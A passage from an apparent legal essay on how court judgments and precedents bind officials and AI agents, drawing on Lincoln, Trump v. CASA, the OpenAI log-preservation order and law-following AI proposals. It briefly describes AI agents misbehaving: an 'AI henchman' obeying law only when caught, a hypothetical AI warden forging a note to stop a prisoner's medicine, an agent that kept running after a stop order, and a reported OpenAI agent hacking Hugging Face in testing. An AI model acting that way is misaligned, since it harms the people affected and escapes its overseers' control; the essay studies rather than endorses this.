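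Blackman's point does not show that the segregationists were right to wait for lawsuits. By 1958 a unanimous Court had ruled, judges across the South were bound to follow it, and a school board that made parents sue could expect to lose. Lincoln had wanted a contest that might change the Court's mind, and one good test case is enough for that. Making every family in every district bring its own suit would test little more. But Lincoln's distinction by itself is not enough to condemn this delay, because a board that desegregated only when a judge ordered it to had obeyed every judgment against it.

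*Cooper* did not settle the matter in practice either. Desegregation in the South sped up only after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let the attorney general sue school districts and let federal agencies cut off their funding. Congress did more to apply *Brown* beyond its parties than the Court did in *Cooper* by declaring that everyone was already bound.

### A suggestion about health insurance

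In *King v. Burwell*, the 2015 challenge to federal health insurance subsidies, nonacquiescence would instead have helped people who had not sued. If the government had lost and followed Baude's suggestion, it would have obeyed the judgment for the four people who sued but declined to follow the precedent for anyone else, so millions of others would have kept their subsidies.

The political scientist Matthew Franck objected that a judgment against a cabinet secretary should govern what she does in general. Under his principle, the Social Security policy would also have been wrong, since the secretary in charge of that agency had lost her cases too. *Mendoza* contradicts him on the narrow legal point, because it lets the government litigate the same question again against a new opponent.

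The suggestion has a different weakness. Lincoln's distinction leaves people outside a case free to sue, so that a court can eventually apply the case's reasoning to them, but someone who receives a subsidy has no reason to sue over it. A few others might have been able to sue, chiefly employers whose tax penalties depended on the subsidies. Even so, the administration could have continued for a long time with a policy that the Supreme Court had just called unlawful.

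### What the Solicitor General said in May 2025

In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to stop recognising the citizenship of some children born in the United States. The order covered children whose mothers were in the country unlawfully or temporarily and whose fathers were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Several judges blocked it nationwide. The administration took *Trump v. CASA* to the Supreme Court, arguing only that the judges should have limited that protection to the people who had sued. It did not ask the justices to decide whether the order was lawful.

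The Supreme Court's transcript of the argument on 15 May 2025 shows Justice Elena Kagan asking Solicitor General John Sauer, who represents the government before the Court, to assume that the order was illegal. She asked whether the government would stop applying the order to everyone else in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, if one person sued and won in the federal appeals court there. Sauer said the government's general practice was to respect an appeals court's precedent within that court's circuit, but that there were exceptions, and he would not commit himself in this case. Kagan said this meant the government would treat the order as illegal only for "this one guy who brought the suit".

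Kagan then supposed that the same man's case reached the Supreme Court and he won there. Sauer answered that this would be "a nationwide precedent that the government would respect". She pointed out that the case might take four years to get there, during which an untold number of children would go without the citizenship they were entitled to. Sauer replied that the children could seek class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. He also said the government would probably oppose one.

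In CNN's transcript (2025), Justice Amy Coney Barrett later tells Sauer that she sees "an actual tension" between these answers and that he seems to be distinguishing between opinions and judgments. She summed up his position as accepting "a Cooper versus Aaron kind of situation" for the Supreme Court but not for the Second Circuit. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Solicitor General Again Won't Commit to Obeying Courts* noted that he had taken a similar position at his confirmation hearing.

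Most of the press coverage focused on Sauer's refusal to promise obedience to the appeals courts. Vladeck thought Sauer was right about that but that his answer about the Supreme Court mattered more. Vladeck explains that a Supreme Court judgment formally binds only the parties and the lower courts in that case. Officials elsewhere are "bound" by the opinion in a looser sense, because if they act against it, someone will probably sue them and win. At the argument, Chief Justice John Roberts described a Supreme Court decision as something that "will bind everything else", without drawing this distinction.

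Vladeck also thinks the concession undercut Sauer's case. The government had argued that federal courts have no power to help nonparties. But if it would drop the order for everyone once a single plaintiff won in the Supreme Court, nonparties would benefit from that ruling just as they do from a nationwide injunction. In Vladeck's view, the real dispute was over who should be protected until the justices decided. The reply is that a court ordering relief for nonparties is different from a government choosing to treat them like the winning plaintiff, which is the distinction Lincoln drew.

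Sauer's promise went further than Lincoln's position, since Lincoln said he would vote against *Dred Scott* while it still stood. But it fell short of Alexander and Schauer's position, because Sauer said what the government *would* do without saying that the Constitution required it. A later administration could decide otherwise.

The Supreme Court sided with the administration on nationwide injunctions on 27 June 2025, SCOTUSblog reported. It ruled six to three that judges' orders may go no further than giving full relief to the people who sued, though it left class actions available. The decision made the difference between a judgment and a precedent matter more. While a case moves through the courts, a person outside it now has to join a class, bring her own suit, or hope officials follow the reasoning of courts that have ruled for others.

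### Merrill's warning of 2026

Merrill returned to the subject in a lecture at Marquette University, which he summarised in *How the Supreme Court's Conception of Its Role Contributes to the Deformation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, March 2026). He cites Lincoln among the thoughtful observers who held that the executive has an "unyielding duty" to obey judgments but may disagree with the opinions that explain them. He warns that the Court has made itself vulnerable to a president who takes this view seriously.

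Merrill observes that the justices insist on a real dispute before they will hear a case, but increasingly use the case to announce a general rule and then send it back for a lower court to work out who wins. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), they described the dispute in detail and then held that judges should generally stop deferring to agencies about what statutes mean. The opinion changed the law for every federal agency, but the judgment only sent the case back, without applying the new rule to the parties.

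A president who obeyed only the Court's judgments could therefore ignore most of what it now does. Merrill fears that a president may "call its bluff", and he is not sure such a president would be wrong. He notes that federal marshals have a statutory duty to enforce judgments but not opinions. He also suspects, though he admits he has no proof, that the justices already avoid crossing the president because they worry about being ignored.

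Alexander and Schauer would answer that the country loses a great deal if officials stop following the Court's opinions, and the Social Security cases support that claim. This gives officials a reason to follow the opinions, but it does not give the Court a way to compel them. The justices could protect themselves to some extent by deciding more of the disputes that come before them, because a president who refused to comply would then be defying an order in favour of a named person.

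## Which court rulings would bind an AI agent

Courts address their orders to people and organisations, such as companies and government agencies. A court cannot jail a computer program for contempt, but an *AI agent*, an AI system that takes actions such as filing documents, making payments or deleting records, can still do what an order forbids. Whether this breaks the order depends mostly on whether the order binds the agent's *operator*, the person, company or public body that deploys and instructs it.

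### Who has to obey an injunction

An injunction is a judge's order to do something or to stop doing it. Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lists the people whom a federal injunction binds, provided they have actual notice of it:

- the parties to the lawsuit;
- the parties' officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys;
- anyone else "in active concert or participation" with any of these people.

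The rule covers employees and helpers so that a party cannot escape an order by having somebody else do what it forbids. But a court cannot "enjoin the world at large", however broadly it words its decree, as Judge Learned Hand wrote in *Alemite Manufacturing Corp. v. Staff* (1930).

The word "agents" in the rule almost certainly does not include AI agents. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else under that person's control. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents do not qualify. He quotes a 2006 restatement of the law under which a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Some scholars disagree, and Kolt suggests that the case for applying agency law may grow stronger as the software becomes more autonomous. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) advises against applying that law directly,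 but recommends using the duties of human agents as a guide for designing the software.

Courts have said little on the subject. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for users. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They were interpreting an anti-hacking statute, not Rule 65. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the judges said they were not trying to create a new legal regime for AI agents.

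For now, a court order affects an AI agent the way it affects payroll software, through the people who have to obey it. Some scholars want to change this. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal to place legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of legal persons. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) predicts that AI agents will be subject to law "as a practical matter" and will also use courts themselves, for example by suing a supplier that failed to deliver.

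### When the operator is a party

If a court orders a company not to use certain files, the company also has to keep its AI agents from using them. For example, the marketing agency Capconvert accused a former employee, Benjamin Brown, of using its confidential information to build a competing business. Capconvert obtained a temporary restraining order that barred Brown and his new company from using that information or any AI agent built or prompted with it.

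Brown admitted that his AI agents had kept using the information. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) reports that he said he had told the agent to "Stop working" and to disable its scheduled jobs, but a background process had kept running. On 28 July 2026 a magistrate judge found that he had violated the order. The judge did not need to decide the agent's legal status, because the order told Brown not to use the agent and he had left it running. Brown also argued that he was a layman, but nothing showed that he had asked an expert whether his method of stopping the agent would work.

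Civil contempt does not depend on intent, as the Supreme Court held in *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.* (1949). This may seem harsh on someone who tried to comply, but otherwise any operator could blame the software. An operator under an order therefore needs to be able to switch its agents off and check that they have stopped.

### When the developer is a party

An order against the company that built an AI agent can change what the agent does for customers who were never in court. In March 2026, before the Ninth Circuit ruled, a trial judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to get into Amazon customers' accounts. According to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*, the injunction defined "AI agents" as software in the Comet browser that could act on websites for a user with some autonomy. It also required Perplexity to notify its human "officers,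 agents, servants, and employees". A customer who asked Comet to buy batteries on Amazon would not have violated the order, but Perplexity would have had to stop the assistant from buying them.

A customer that already has its own copy of the software is in a different position. In 1997 a publisher shipped nearly 6,000 copies of *The Joy of Trek* to distributors and shops before a court issued an injunction against the publisher. According to LexPlug's summary of *Paramount Pictures Corp. v. Carol Publishing Group*, the injunction did not bind the buyers, because they owned their copies and resold them independently. By analogy, a business that had downloaded an AI model before a court enjoined its developer could probably keep running it, though the plaintiff could sue the business separately.

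Sometimes only the operator is a party to a lawsuit, but its AI agent runs on the developer's servers. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), record companies had obtained an order against copycat versions of the music service Grooveshark, and the court had to decide whether the order covered a company providing services to one of those sites. According to LexPlug's account of the case, the court applied the rule that a provider is in "active concert" with someone if it knows of an injunction and directly helps that person violate it, even if the service is automated and the provider has no wish to help. An AI developer that received a copy of an order against one of its customers might therefore have to cut off the forbidden use.

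### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times, eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting are suing OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for copyright infringement. They accuse it of training its models on their articles and of letting users read them through ChatGPT without paying. OpenAI normally erased a chat from its systems within 30 days after a user deleted it. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete the evidence.

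In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside the chats that users had asked it to delete. The publishers renewed their request in May. In her 13 May order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Wang noted that OpenAI still had not said whether it would set those chats aside without an order. She directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

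OpenAI objected the next day in a letter to the judge, saying the order would make it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. On 16 May, Wang declined to reconsider but encouraged both sides to propose limits. At a hearing on 27 May, she clarified that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations.

On 3 June OpenAI asked District Judge Sidney Stein to set the order aside. It argued that nobody had shown that deleted chats would contain useful evidence, that the burden on the company and its users was disproportionate, and that the order rested on a false accusation that it had destroyed data because of the lawsuit. In a footnote to its written objection, OpenAI said it had already taken the steps immediately available to it and was now keeping text prompts and outputs from consumer ChatGPT and from its API, the service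 through which other businesses build on its models. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the company was complying "because we must follow the law". It stored the chats separately, where only a small legal and security team could open them.

Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

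The two sides eventually agreed to end the duty. Under their stipulation and order, filed on 9 October 2025, OpenAI no longer had to preserve new data from 26 September. It still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to almost ninety website domains named by the publishers.

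OpenAI behaved much as Lincoln said the loser of a case should. He was speaking of judgments and this was an interim order, but a party generally has to obey an injunction too until a court changes it, even if the injunction later turns out to be wrong. The order did not bind other AI companies, which could go on deleting chats even though Stein's inference applies equally well to their users. But ChatGPT's users lost control of their deleted chats without being parties to the case. One person asked to join the case to object, and Wang refused on procedural grounds.

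Obeying this order was fairly safe, because OpenAI could delete the chats later if it won, but nobody could recover chats it had already erased. Wang's later order to give the publishers 20 million chat logs was harder to undo, and in December 2025 she refused to suspend it while Stein reviewed it. OpenAI wrote in its memorandum of 10 December that it had "no choice but to prepare" to hand the logs over once it had removed identifying details. It complied after Stein ruled, according to its page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. Lincoln's rule has no exemption for orders with permanent effects, so a party that objects to one needs to ask a court for a stay before complying.

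### Rulings from other cases and other courts

A case between other people matters to an operator or developer only as a precedent, unless the operator or developer is helping one of the parties break an order. If another company's AI agent uses a competitor's files, the order against Brown does not bind that company, but it should expect a judge to reject the excuse Brown tried.

A ruling's weight as precedent depends on the court. The magistrate judge's ruling against Brown may persuade other judges but does not bind them. The Ninth Circuit's opinion on Perplexity binds federal trial judges in the western states on the same question under the anti-hacking statute, but a federal judge in New York may disagree with it.

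Other litigants' choices have even less authority. In the dispute over the 20 million logs, the publishers and Wang pointed out that Anthropic, another AI company, had been willing to produce five million conversations in a different lawsuit. OpenAI replied that Anthropic's decision "does not establish a precedent here". OpenAI was right that a rival's concession could not bind it, but a judge may reasonably treat that concession as evidence that producing so many chats is feasible.

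A court's orders, unlike its precedents, can bind a party's conduct in other countries if the court has authority over that party. The Fourth Circuit's opinion in *dmarcian, Inc. v. DMARC Advisor BV* describes a dispute between two email-security companies in which an American judge ordered the Dutch one to file a document with a court in the Netherlands. The company filed it, and the Dutch court reversed its own earlier decision as a result. The American judge still held the company in contempt and ordered it to pay $400,000 because it had not filed the document the way he had directed. An AI agent told to "file this with the court" could make the same mistake if it filed the document but missed the judge's instructions on how to do so.

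An appeal does not by itself suspend an injunction. The losing party needs a stay, a court order that pauses the injunction. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported that the trial judge refused to stay the injunction against Perplexity for the whole appeal but granted a seven-day stay. The Ninth Circuit then granted its own stay, and on 4 August 2026 it set the injunction aside in Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. An AI agent that had read only the March injunction would still refuse purchases that no order now forbids.

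### One claimant and 400 others

Suppose a court finds that a benefits agency has misread a statute and orders it to pay Ruth Keane $6,000. The agency uses an AI agent to approve or refuse claims. The agency has turned down 400 other people on the same reading of the statute. Its head thinks the judge was wrong and tells the AI agent to refuse them all.

In Lincoln's terms, the parties are Keane and the agency, and the object of the suit is her $6,000. The judgment requires the agency to pay her. Even if the agency's head disagrees with the court, she cannot have the AI agent withhold the money, and she would risk contempt if she tried.

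The agency also cannot take the money back based on the reading that the court rejected. It could easily do so by accident if its software still uses the old rule, because a routine check next month may flag Keane's $6,000 as an overpayment and start recovering it. To obey the judgment, the agency has to record it as an exception that applies to every later check.

The judgment does not decide the claims of the other 400. They were not parties, so refusing them does not violate the order, and the head's instruction is an example of nonacquiescence. But the judgment does not authorise the refusals. The statute still applies to all 400, and if the court read it correctly, the agency owes them money and each of them can sue. The judgment also does not establish that their cases are the same as Keane's, since some may have missed a deadline or earned too much to qualify.

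Small changes to the facts would change the answer. If Keane had sued on behalf of a class that included the 400, the judgment would cover them too. If the court had set aside the agency's rule instead of only ordering a payment, the AI agent could no longer use that rule to refuse anyone. Some of the 400 may have won orders of their own. The agency therefore needs to check each person's case and the terms of the judgment before it carries out a blanket instruction. Whether an AI agent should follow the instruction for people no order protects is a separate question.

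### Forged, unclear and expired orders

An AI agent that reads incoming mail may receive a forged court order to freeze an account or release a file. The safest check is to look up the case in the court's own records, without using any link or telephone number in the message. But an operator cannot ignore an order just because it arrives irregularly. Actual notice under Rule 65 can come "by personal service or otherwise", so an emailed copy of a genuine injunction can be enough. It is less clear whether an operator has notice if only its AI agent has read the email.

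Genuine orders also sometimes fail to reach the people who must act on them. The U.S. Attorney's Office admitted that the government had not complied with an order of 15 January 2026 because its lawyer had not forwarded it. An AI agent could help by forwarding orders promptly, but it could also misread them or rely on rulings that do not exist. In February 2026, a judge in the District of Kansas found that five lawyers had broken court rules by signing filings that contained fabricated and misrepresented legal authority without checking an AI system's output. A judge or opposing lawyer may catch an invented case in a filing, but an AI agent acting on an invented order may pay out money before anyone checks whether the order is real.

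Other orders are hard to interpret. Rule 65 requires an injunction to describe what it forbids or requires "in reasonable detail", but Hessick and Morley (2021), in *Interpreting Injunctions*, found that courts use an "astonishingly wide range of contradictory approaches" to reading injunctions. An AI agent that took the words "all output log data" in Wang's May 2025 order literally would have kept the Enterprise chats too, needlessly breaking OpenAI's promises to those customers. The remedy is to ask the judge, who may clarify an injunction to prevent "unwitting contempt", as the court noted in *One11 Imports v. NuOp* (2016).

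Finally, an official may tell the AI agent that an order no longer applies. This may be true, since orders expire and judges suspend or withdraw them, but it may be only partly true. Suppose an OpenAI manager had announced in October 2025 that the preservation order was over and told an AI agent to resume normal deletion. Unless the agent read the new order, it could have erased data from earlier months that the company still had to keep.

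The official may also present a legal opinion as fact. In April 2025 a federal judge in Florida blocked a state immigration law and said her order covered local police as well as the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier. Uthmeier argued that the police were not parties, a serious objection under Rule 65 that he was free to raise on appeal. But he also told police agencies in a letter that no order properly restrained them, and in June the judge held him in civil contempt. An AI agent that received such a letter could check the court's records for a stay or a later order. If it found neither, it would have good reason to treat the original order as still in force.

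## Whether an AI should treat a court's reasoning as open to dispute

The head of the benefits agency thinks the court misread the statute when it awarded Ruth Keane her $6,000, and she has told the agency's AI agent to refuse 400 people with similar claims. An AI agent that can read the court's opinion can also argue for and against it. Whether those arguments should affect what it does depends on whether it is obeying a judgment, predicting how courts will rule, saying that a ruling is wrong, or acting against a precedent. Lincoln's distinction gives a different answer for each. He was thinking of voters and officials, though, so extending his answers to software needs a separate argument.

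### Four things an AI can do with a ruling

Lincoln held that the parties to a case must obey the judgment even when it is wrong. An AI agent that works for a party is like a marshal who collects a debt and may not ask whether the debtor really owed it. The agent's own reading of the statute does not affect whether Keane gets her money.

The accuracy of a legal prediction does not depend on whether the ruling was right. A lawyer in 1857 who thought Taney's opinion was a disgrace still had to tell a slave's friends that a federal lawsuit was useless. An AI that gives legal advice owes its users the same accuracy. If its view of what courts should do affects its predictions, people will bring hopeless cases or give up good ones.

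Lincoln said for years that *Dred Scott* was wrong. Even Alexander and Schauer, who want every official to follow the Court's reading of the Constitution, let officials say that the Court has erred. An AI can also say that a court has erred, provided it tells the user what the ruling requires and how judges are likely to treat it.

Lincoln defended acting against a precedent only for people who had a power of their own, such as a member of Congress casting a vote or a president signing a bill. He meant to act openly against a ruling he considered unsettled, to get the Court to reverse itself, and he would have obeyed any judgment that resulted. An AI agent has no such power. When it refuses a claim, it uses the agency's power, so it can only carry out someone else's decision to act against a precedent.

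The Treasury's 1862 dispute over a ship's Black captain is a good model for how such a decision should be handled. Attorney General Bates, not the crew of the revenue cutter, decided whether Taney's ruling on citizenship still mattered. The question reached him through the Treasury, and he signed an opinion that gave his reasons.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed proposal for how AI agents should treat the law. It proposes that developers build agents that serve their operators loyally but refuse to break the law for them, and that legislators require this where the stakes are high, especially in government. The law would place these duties on the agents themselves. *The Law-Following AI Framework* explains that the idea draws on the law of human agents, who must obey the law whatever their employer tells them, so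 that an employer cannot profit by having someone else break it.

They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that obeys the law only when breaking it would do its operator too much harm. They compare it to the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who looks at the law only to find out what will happen to him. A henchman at the benefits agency would pay Keane, because withholding her money risks contempt of court. It would refuse the other 400, because most will never sue. The Social Security Administration's policy of the 1980s had much the same effect without any AI.

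O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an injunction does not solve this problem. A court can order an official to stop her AI agent from doing something illegal, but an agent loyal only to her would still do it if it could keep her from being held in contempt. The agent therefore has to be designed to obey judgments.

A hypothetical case illustrates the danger of letting an AI agent run a prison. A prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight, and the warden punishes him for disrespect by forging a doctor's note that stops the doses. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner has nobody to sue under the civil rights statute, because the software is not a "person" under the statute, the medical staff were deceived,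 and the state is immune in this example.

Lincoln could tolerate officials who acted on their own reading of the Constitution partly because anyone they harmed could go to court and win a judgment. That protection disappears if an AI agent takes the official's place and there is no one left to sue. A benefits claimant is better off than the prisoner because she can usually still sue the agency for the money.

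O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law. They are open to letting an agent run some legal risk and do not insist that it obey every law perfectly. A benefits statute might fall outside that core, although they list deciding who gets benefits among the powers that government agents could abuse. A shorter piece, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), argues that governments should verify before deployment that an agent will obey the law even when someone instructs it not to. The idea has since drawn in more scholars. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which has 32 authors, more cautiously calls law-following AI a "plausibly desirable" form of the technology.

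### When the law is unclear

An agent that must refuse illegal instructions needs a way to tell what is illegal when people disagree. O'Keefe and colleagues consider two methods but do not settle on one.

An AI agent could rely on its own reading of the legal materials. One worry is that it might reach "radically unorthodox" conclusions and act on them, which could destabilise the legal system. It would also be hard to tell an honest reading from a rationalisation of whatever the agent's operator wanted.

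They find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would decide and act accordingly. This ties the agent to a human authority, and they think judges' interpretations deserve "special solicitude" even from people not bound by a judgment. Lincoln thought officials owed the Court similar respect in parallel cases. But he thought an official could show that respect and still disagree with the Court, whereas an agent that always did what it expected a court to order could not.

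The predictive method needs rules about what the agent may take into account. The agent should not count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon. Federal judges already work under a similar restriction. When a case depends on a point of state law that the state's courts have not settled, federal judges predict how the state's highest court would rule, but they may not base the prediction on a rumour that the swing justice takes bribes. There is also no ruling to predict when a rule binds the executive but is unlikely ever to come before a court, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge.

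*Dred Scott* shows a deeper difficulty with an AI agent acting on its predictions of how a court will rule. Suppose that in July 1862 such an agent had been handling federal business in a western territory when a slave there claimed freedom under the Act Lincoln had just signed, which banned slavery in the territories. The agent could reasonably have predicted that Taney's Court would strike down this ban too, and so refused to apply an Act of Congress that freed people. By the end of 1864, when Lincoln's appointments had changed the Court, the agent would have reversed itself, although no court had ruled on the Act and nobody had amended the Constitution.

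Predicting the courts can also lead an agent to disregard a precedent that is still binding. When President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025, *Humphrey's Executor* still protected her. An agent that correctly predicted the Supreme Court's 2026 decision would have treated the firing as lawful, while one that predicted a trial judge's ruling would have treated it as illegal, because *Humphrey's* still bound trial judges. An instruction to predict the courts must therefore specify which court and when.

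### When the president and the courts disagree

The president can adopt interpretations of the law that bind the rest of the executive branch, but usually leaves this to the attorney general and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues raise, but do not answer, the question of whether Congress would intrude on that authority by requiring federal agencies to use AI agents that sometimes refuse to follow the president's reading.

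Lincoln's distinction between judgment and precedent suggests a partial answer. If Congress required these agents only to obey judgments, the president would lose no power on Baude's view, because he already has to obey them. Paulsen would still object, because he thinks a president may refuse a judgment. If Congress required the agents to follow the courts' *reasoning* over the president's in every case, it would build judicial supremacy into the government's software. Lincoln rejected that degree of deference in 1861, and Sauer declined to promise it to the appeals courts in 2025.

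*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a scenario and quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues, suggests that military AI systems could default to leaving constitutional crises to human soldiers. That may be wise when someone is ordering troops into a capital, but it is hard to stay neutral when one side benefits from delay. An AI agent that controlled the gate at Fort McHenry and stayed out of the dispute between Taney and General Cadwalader would have left John Merryman in his cell.

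O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about concentrating power in judges. If every law-following agent updated its reading of the law whenever a court ruled, a single district judge could change what agents did across the whole government. They suggest that disputes about the law governing these agents go first to a panel of district judges drawn at random from around the country. Congress already uses three-judge panels for certain election cases. A random panel would reduce the influence of one eccentric judge, but it would not resolve Lincoln's complaint about courts fixing policy "the instant" they rule. *Dred Scott* could not take effect that quickly in 1857, because news had to travel and officials had to decide what to make of it, but software could apply a new opinion in every office the same afternoon.

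### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

The companies that build AI models have written accounts of how the models should treat law and authority. In January 2026, Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models, a statement of values addressed mainly to the model. The company describes it as a crucial part of training in the accompanying post, *Claude new constitution*.

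In the version online in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lists circumventing constitutional limits among the illegitimate ways to use or gain power. Its examples are postponing elections indefinitely and "ignoring judicial rulings". The second example covers what Governor Faubus did at Little Rock. It is less clear whether it covers a senator who votes for a law that the Supreme Court's reasoning would condemn. As in *Cooper v. Aaron*, the same expression is used for both defying an order and disagreeing with an opinion. A model that read the phrase broadly would have to count Lincoln's ban on slavery in the territories as an illegitimate use of power.

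Other parts of the document support the narrower sense. Anthropic asks Claude to judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair, whether power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether people act openly. Lincoln does well on all three because he announced his plan in public, stood for election on it and promised to obey any judgment that followed. An agency that quietly relies on poor claimants giving up does badly on checks and openness.

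The document also gives the law less weight than the law-following proposal does. For O'Keefe and colleagues, the law limits what an agent may do for its operator. Anthropic lists the rule of law among many values for Claude to weigh, in no particular order, including equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups. It adds that laws can fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, and that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. Claude might therefore object that refusing the 400 claimants is unfair, even if no law forbids it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal commentary, treats this as a form of conscientious objection and notes that Anthropic actively encourages it.

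OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company organised the new version around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi compares the old and new texts and finds that the root level, whose rules outrank instructions from developers and users, now puts more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws". He thinks this change in emphasis is a mistake, but notes that most of the key elements appear in both versions.

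At the benefits agency these two principles conflict. The head's intent is clear, so faithfulness to it favours refusing the 400. The rule about applicable laws might override that intent, but only if the court's opinion in Keane's case is law that applies to people who were not in it. Merrill and Hartnett were debating that question, and the word "applicable" does not settle it.

Both companies warn that their models may not live up to these documents. Anthropic says training is difficult and some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution. OpenAI told reporters that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. CNA links the revision to the scrutiny that followed after one of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. A government that wants an agent to respect court orders therefore needs to test how the agent behaves.

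### How models have handled precedent in experiments

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) is the best-known test of how a language model treats precedent. It repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 U.S. federal judges, this time having OpenAI's GPT-4o decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes prosecution. The four versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

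Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* reports that the human judges were more easily swayed by "legally irrelevant" factors. The newspaper column it reproduces says this might be either a failing in the judges or a kind of wisdom.

A judge who followed precedent as GPT-4o did would probably have freed Scott in Missouri in 1852. But after March 1857, the same habit would have led that judge to apply Taney's opinion to the next slave who sued.

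The experiment has limits as evidence about AI agents. If the researchers divided the 31 judges evenly among the four versions, only about eight judges saw each one. The experiment also put the model in the role of a judge, who has a duty to follow higher courts, so it doesn't show how a model would treat a precedent while working for an agency head who disagreed with the court. It tested only one model, released in 2024, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

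Other experiments suggest that a model's legal conclusions depend heavily on wording. The law professor Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each phrased 2,000 different ways, and the answers varied with the phrasing. *LLMs in Court* compared GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA on standard collections of legal tasks, including CaseHOLD, in which a model must identify the holding of a cited case from several candidates. The models differed from one another, and small changes to the prompt altered their conclusions. The study groups the weaknesses it found into omission, injection and framing.

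These results are consistent with Posner and Saran's, since a model can tend to follow precedent when the prompt presents one clearly and still answer closer questions inconsistently. But they weigh against letting an AI agent decide for itself when a court is wrong. The official who writes the instruction may be able to word it to get the legal conclusion she wants. The models tested were older, and newer ones may be more consistent, but establishing that would require testing the models that agencies actually use.

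The choice of measure is another problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing, found that every model tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. The researchers took this as a sign that well-prompted models could sentence more accurately than people. The result does suggest consistency, which matters to defendants. But measuring closeness to the average judge would have counted against Curtis and McLean, who dissented in Dred Scott.

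In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the idea that a language model's output can serve as objective evidence of what a legal text means. If they are right, an agency head who thinks the court misread the statute gains no independent evidence when her AI agent agrees. Posner said in a lecture that models were unlikely to replace human judges anytime soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

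### The case for letting an AI disagree with a court

The simplest reason for an AI to treat a court's reasoning as open to dispute is honesty. Suppose a student asks whether Black Americans had any part in adopting the Constitution. An AI that treated a court's findings as beyond dispute would repeat Taney's false claim that they had none. A court's authority to decide a case does not change the historical fact that some Black Americans voted in North Carolina in 1787.

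Anthropic wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and this applies to law as well as facts, though legal disagreements are harder to check. Anthropic also considers it dishonest to be deliberately vague to avoid controversy. But it warns that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. Lincoln handled a similar risk well at Cooper Union, where he told his listeners to look in the Constitution for the words Taney claimed were there. An AI that thinks a ruling is wrong can likewise show users the text and the dissent, and let them judge.

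People need help to challenge bad precedents in court, as the parents in *Brown* challenged *Plessy*. An AI that refused to draft such arguments would favour whichever side the existing precedents favoured. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude can write a persuasive brief on request without breaching honesty, because Claude and the user both know that the brief doesn't state Claude's own opinion. O'Keefe and colleagues go further and say that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

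The most serious reason is the danger of automating an error. If an AI agent in every customs house had applied Taney's definition of a citizen, every Black captain in the coasting trade would have lost his command at once. Perhaps no official would have been puzzled enough to write to Chase, and Bates might never have given his opinion. This is a good argument for building agents that notice when they are applying a doubtful ruling and tell someone, but a much weaker one for building agents that would have cleared the captain's schooner on their own authority.

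### The case against

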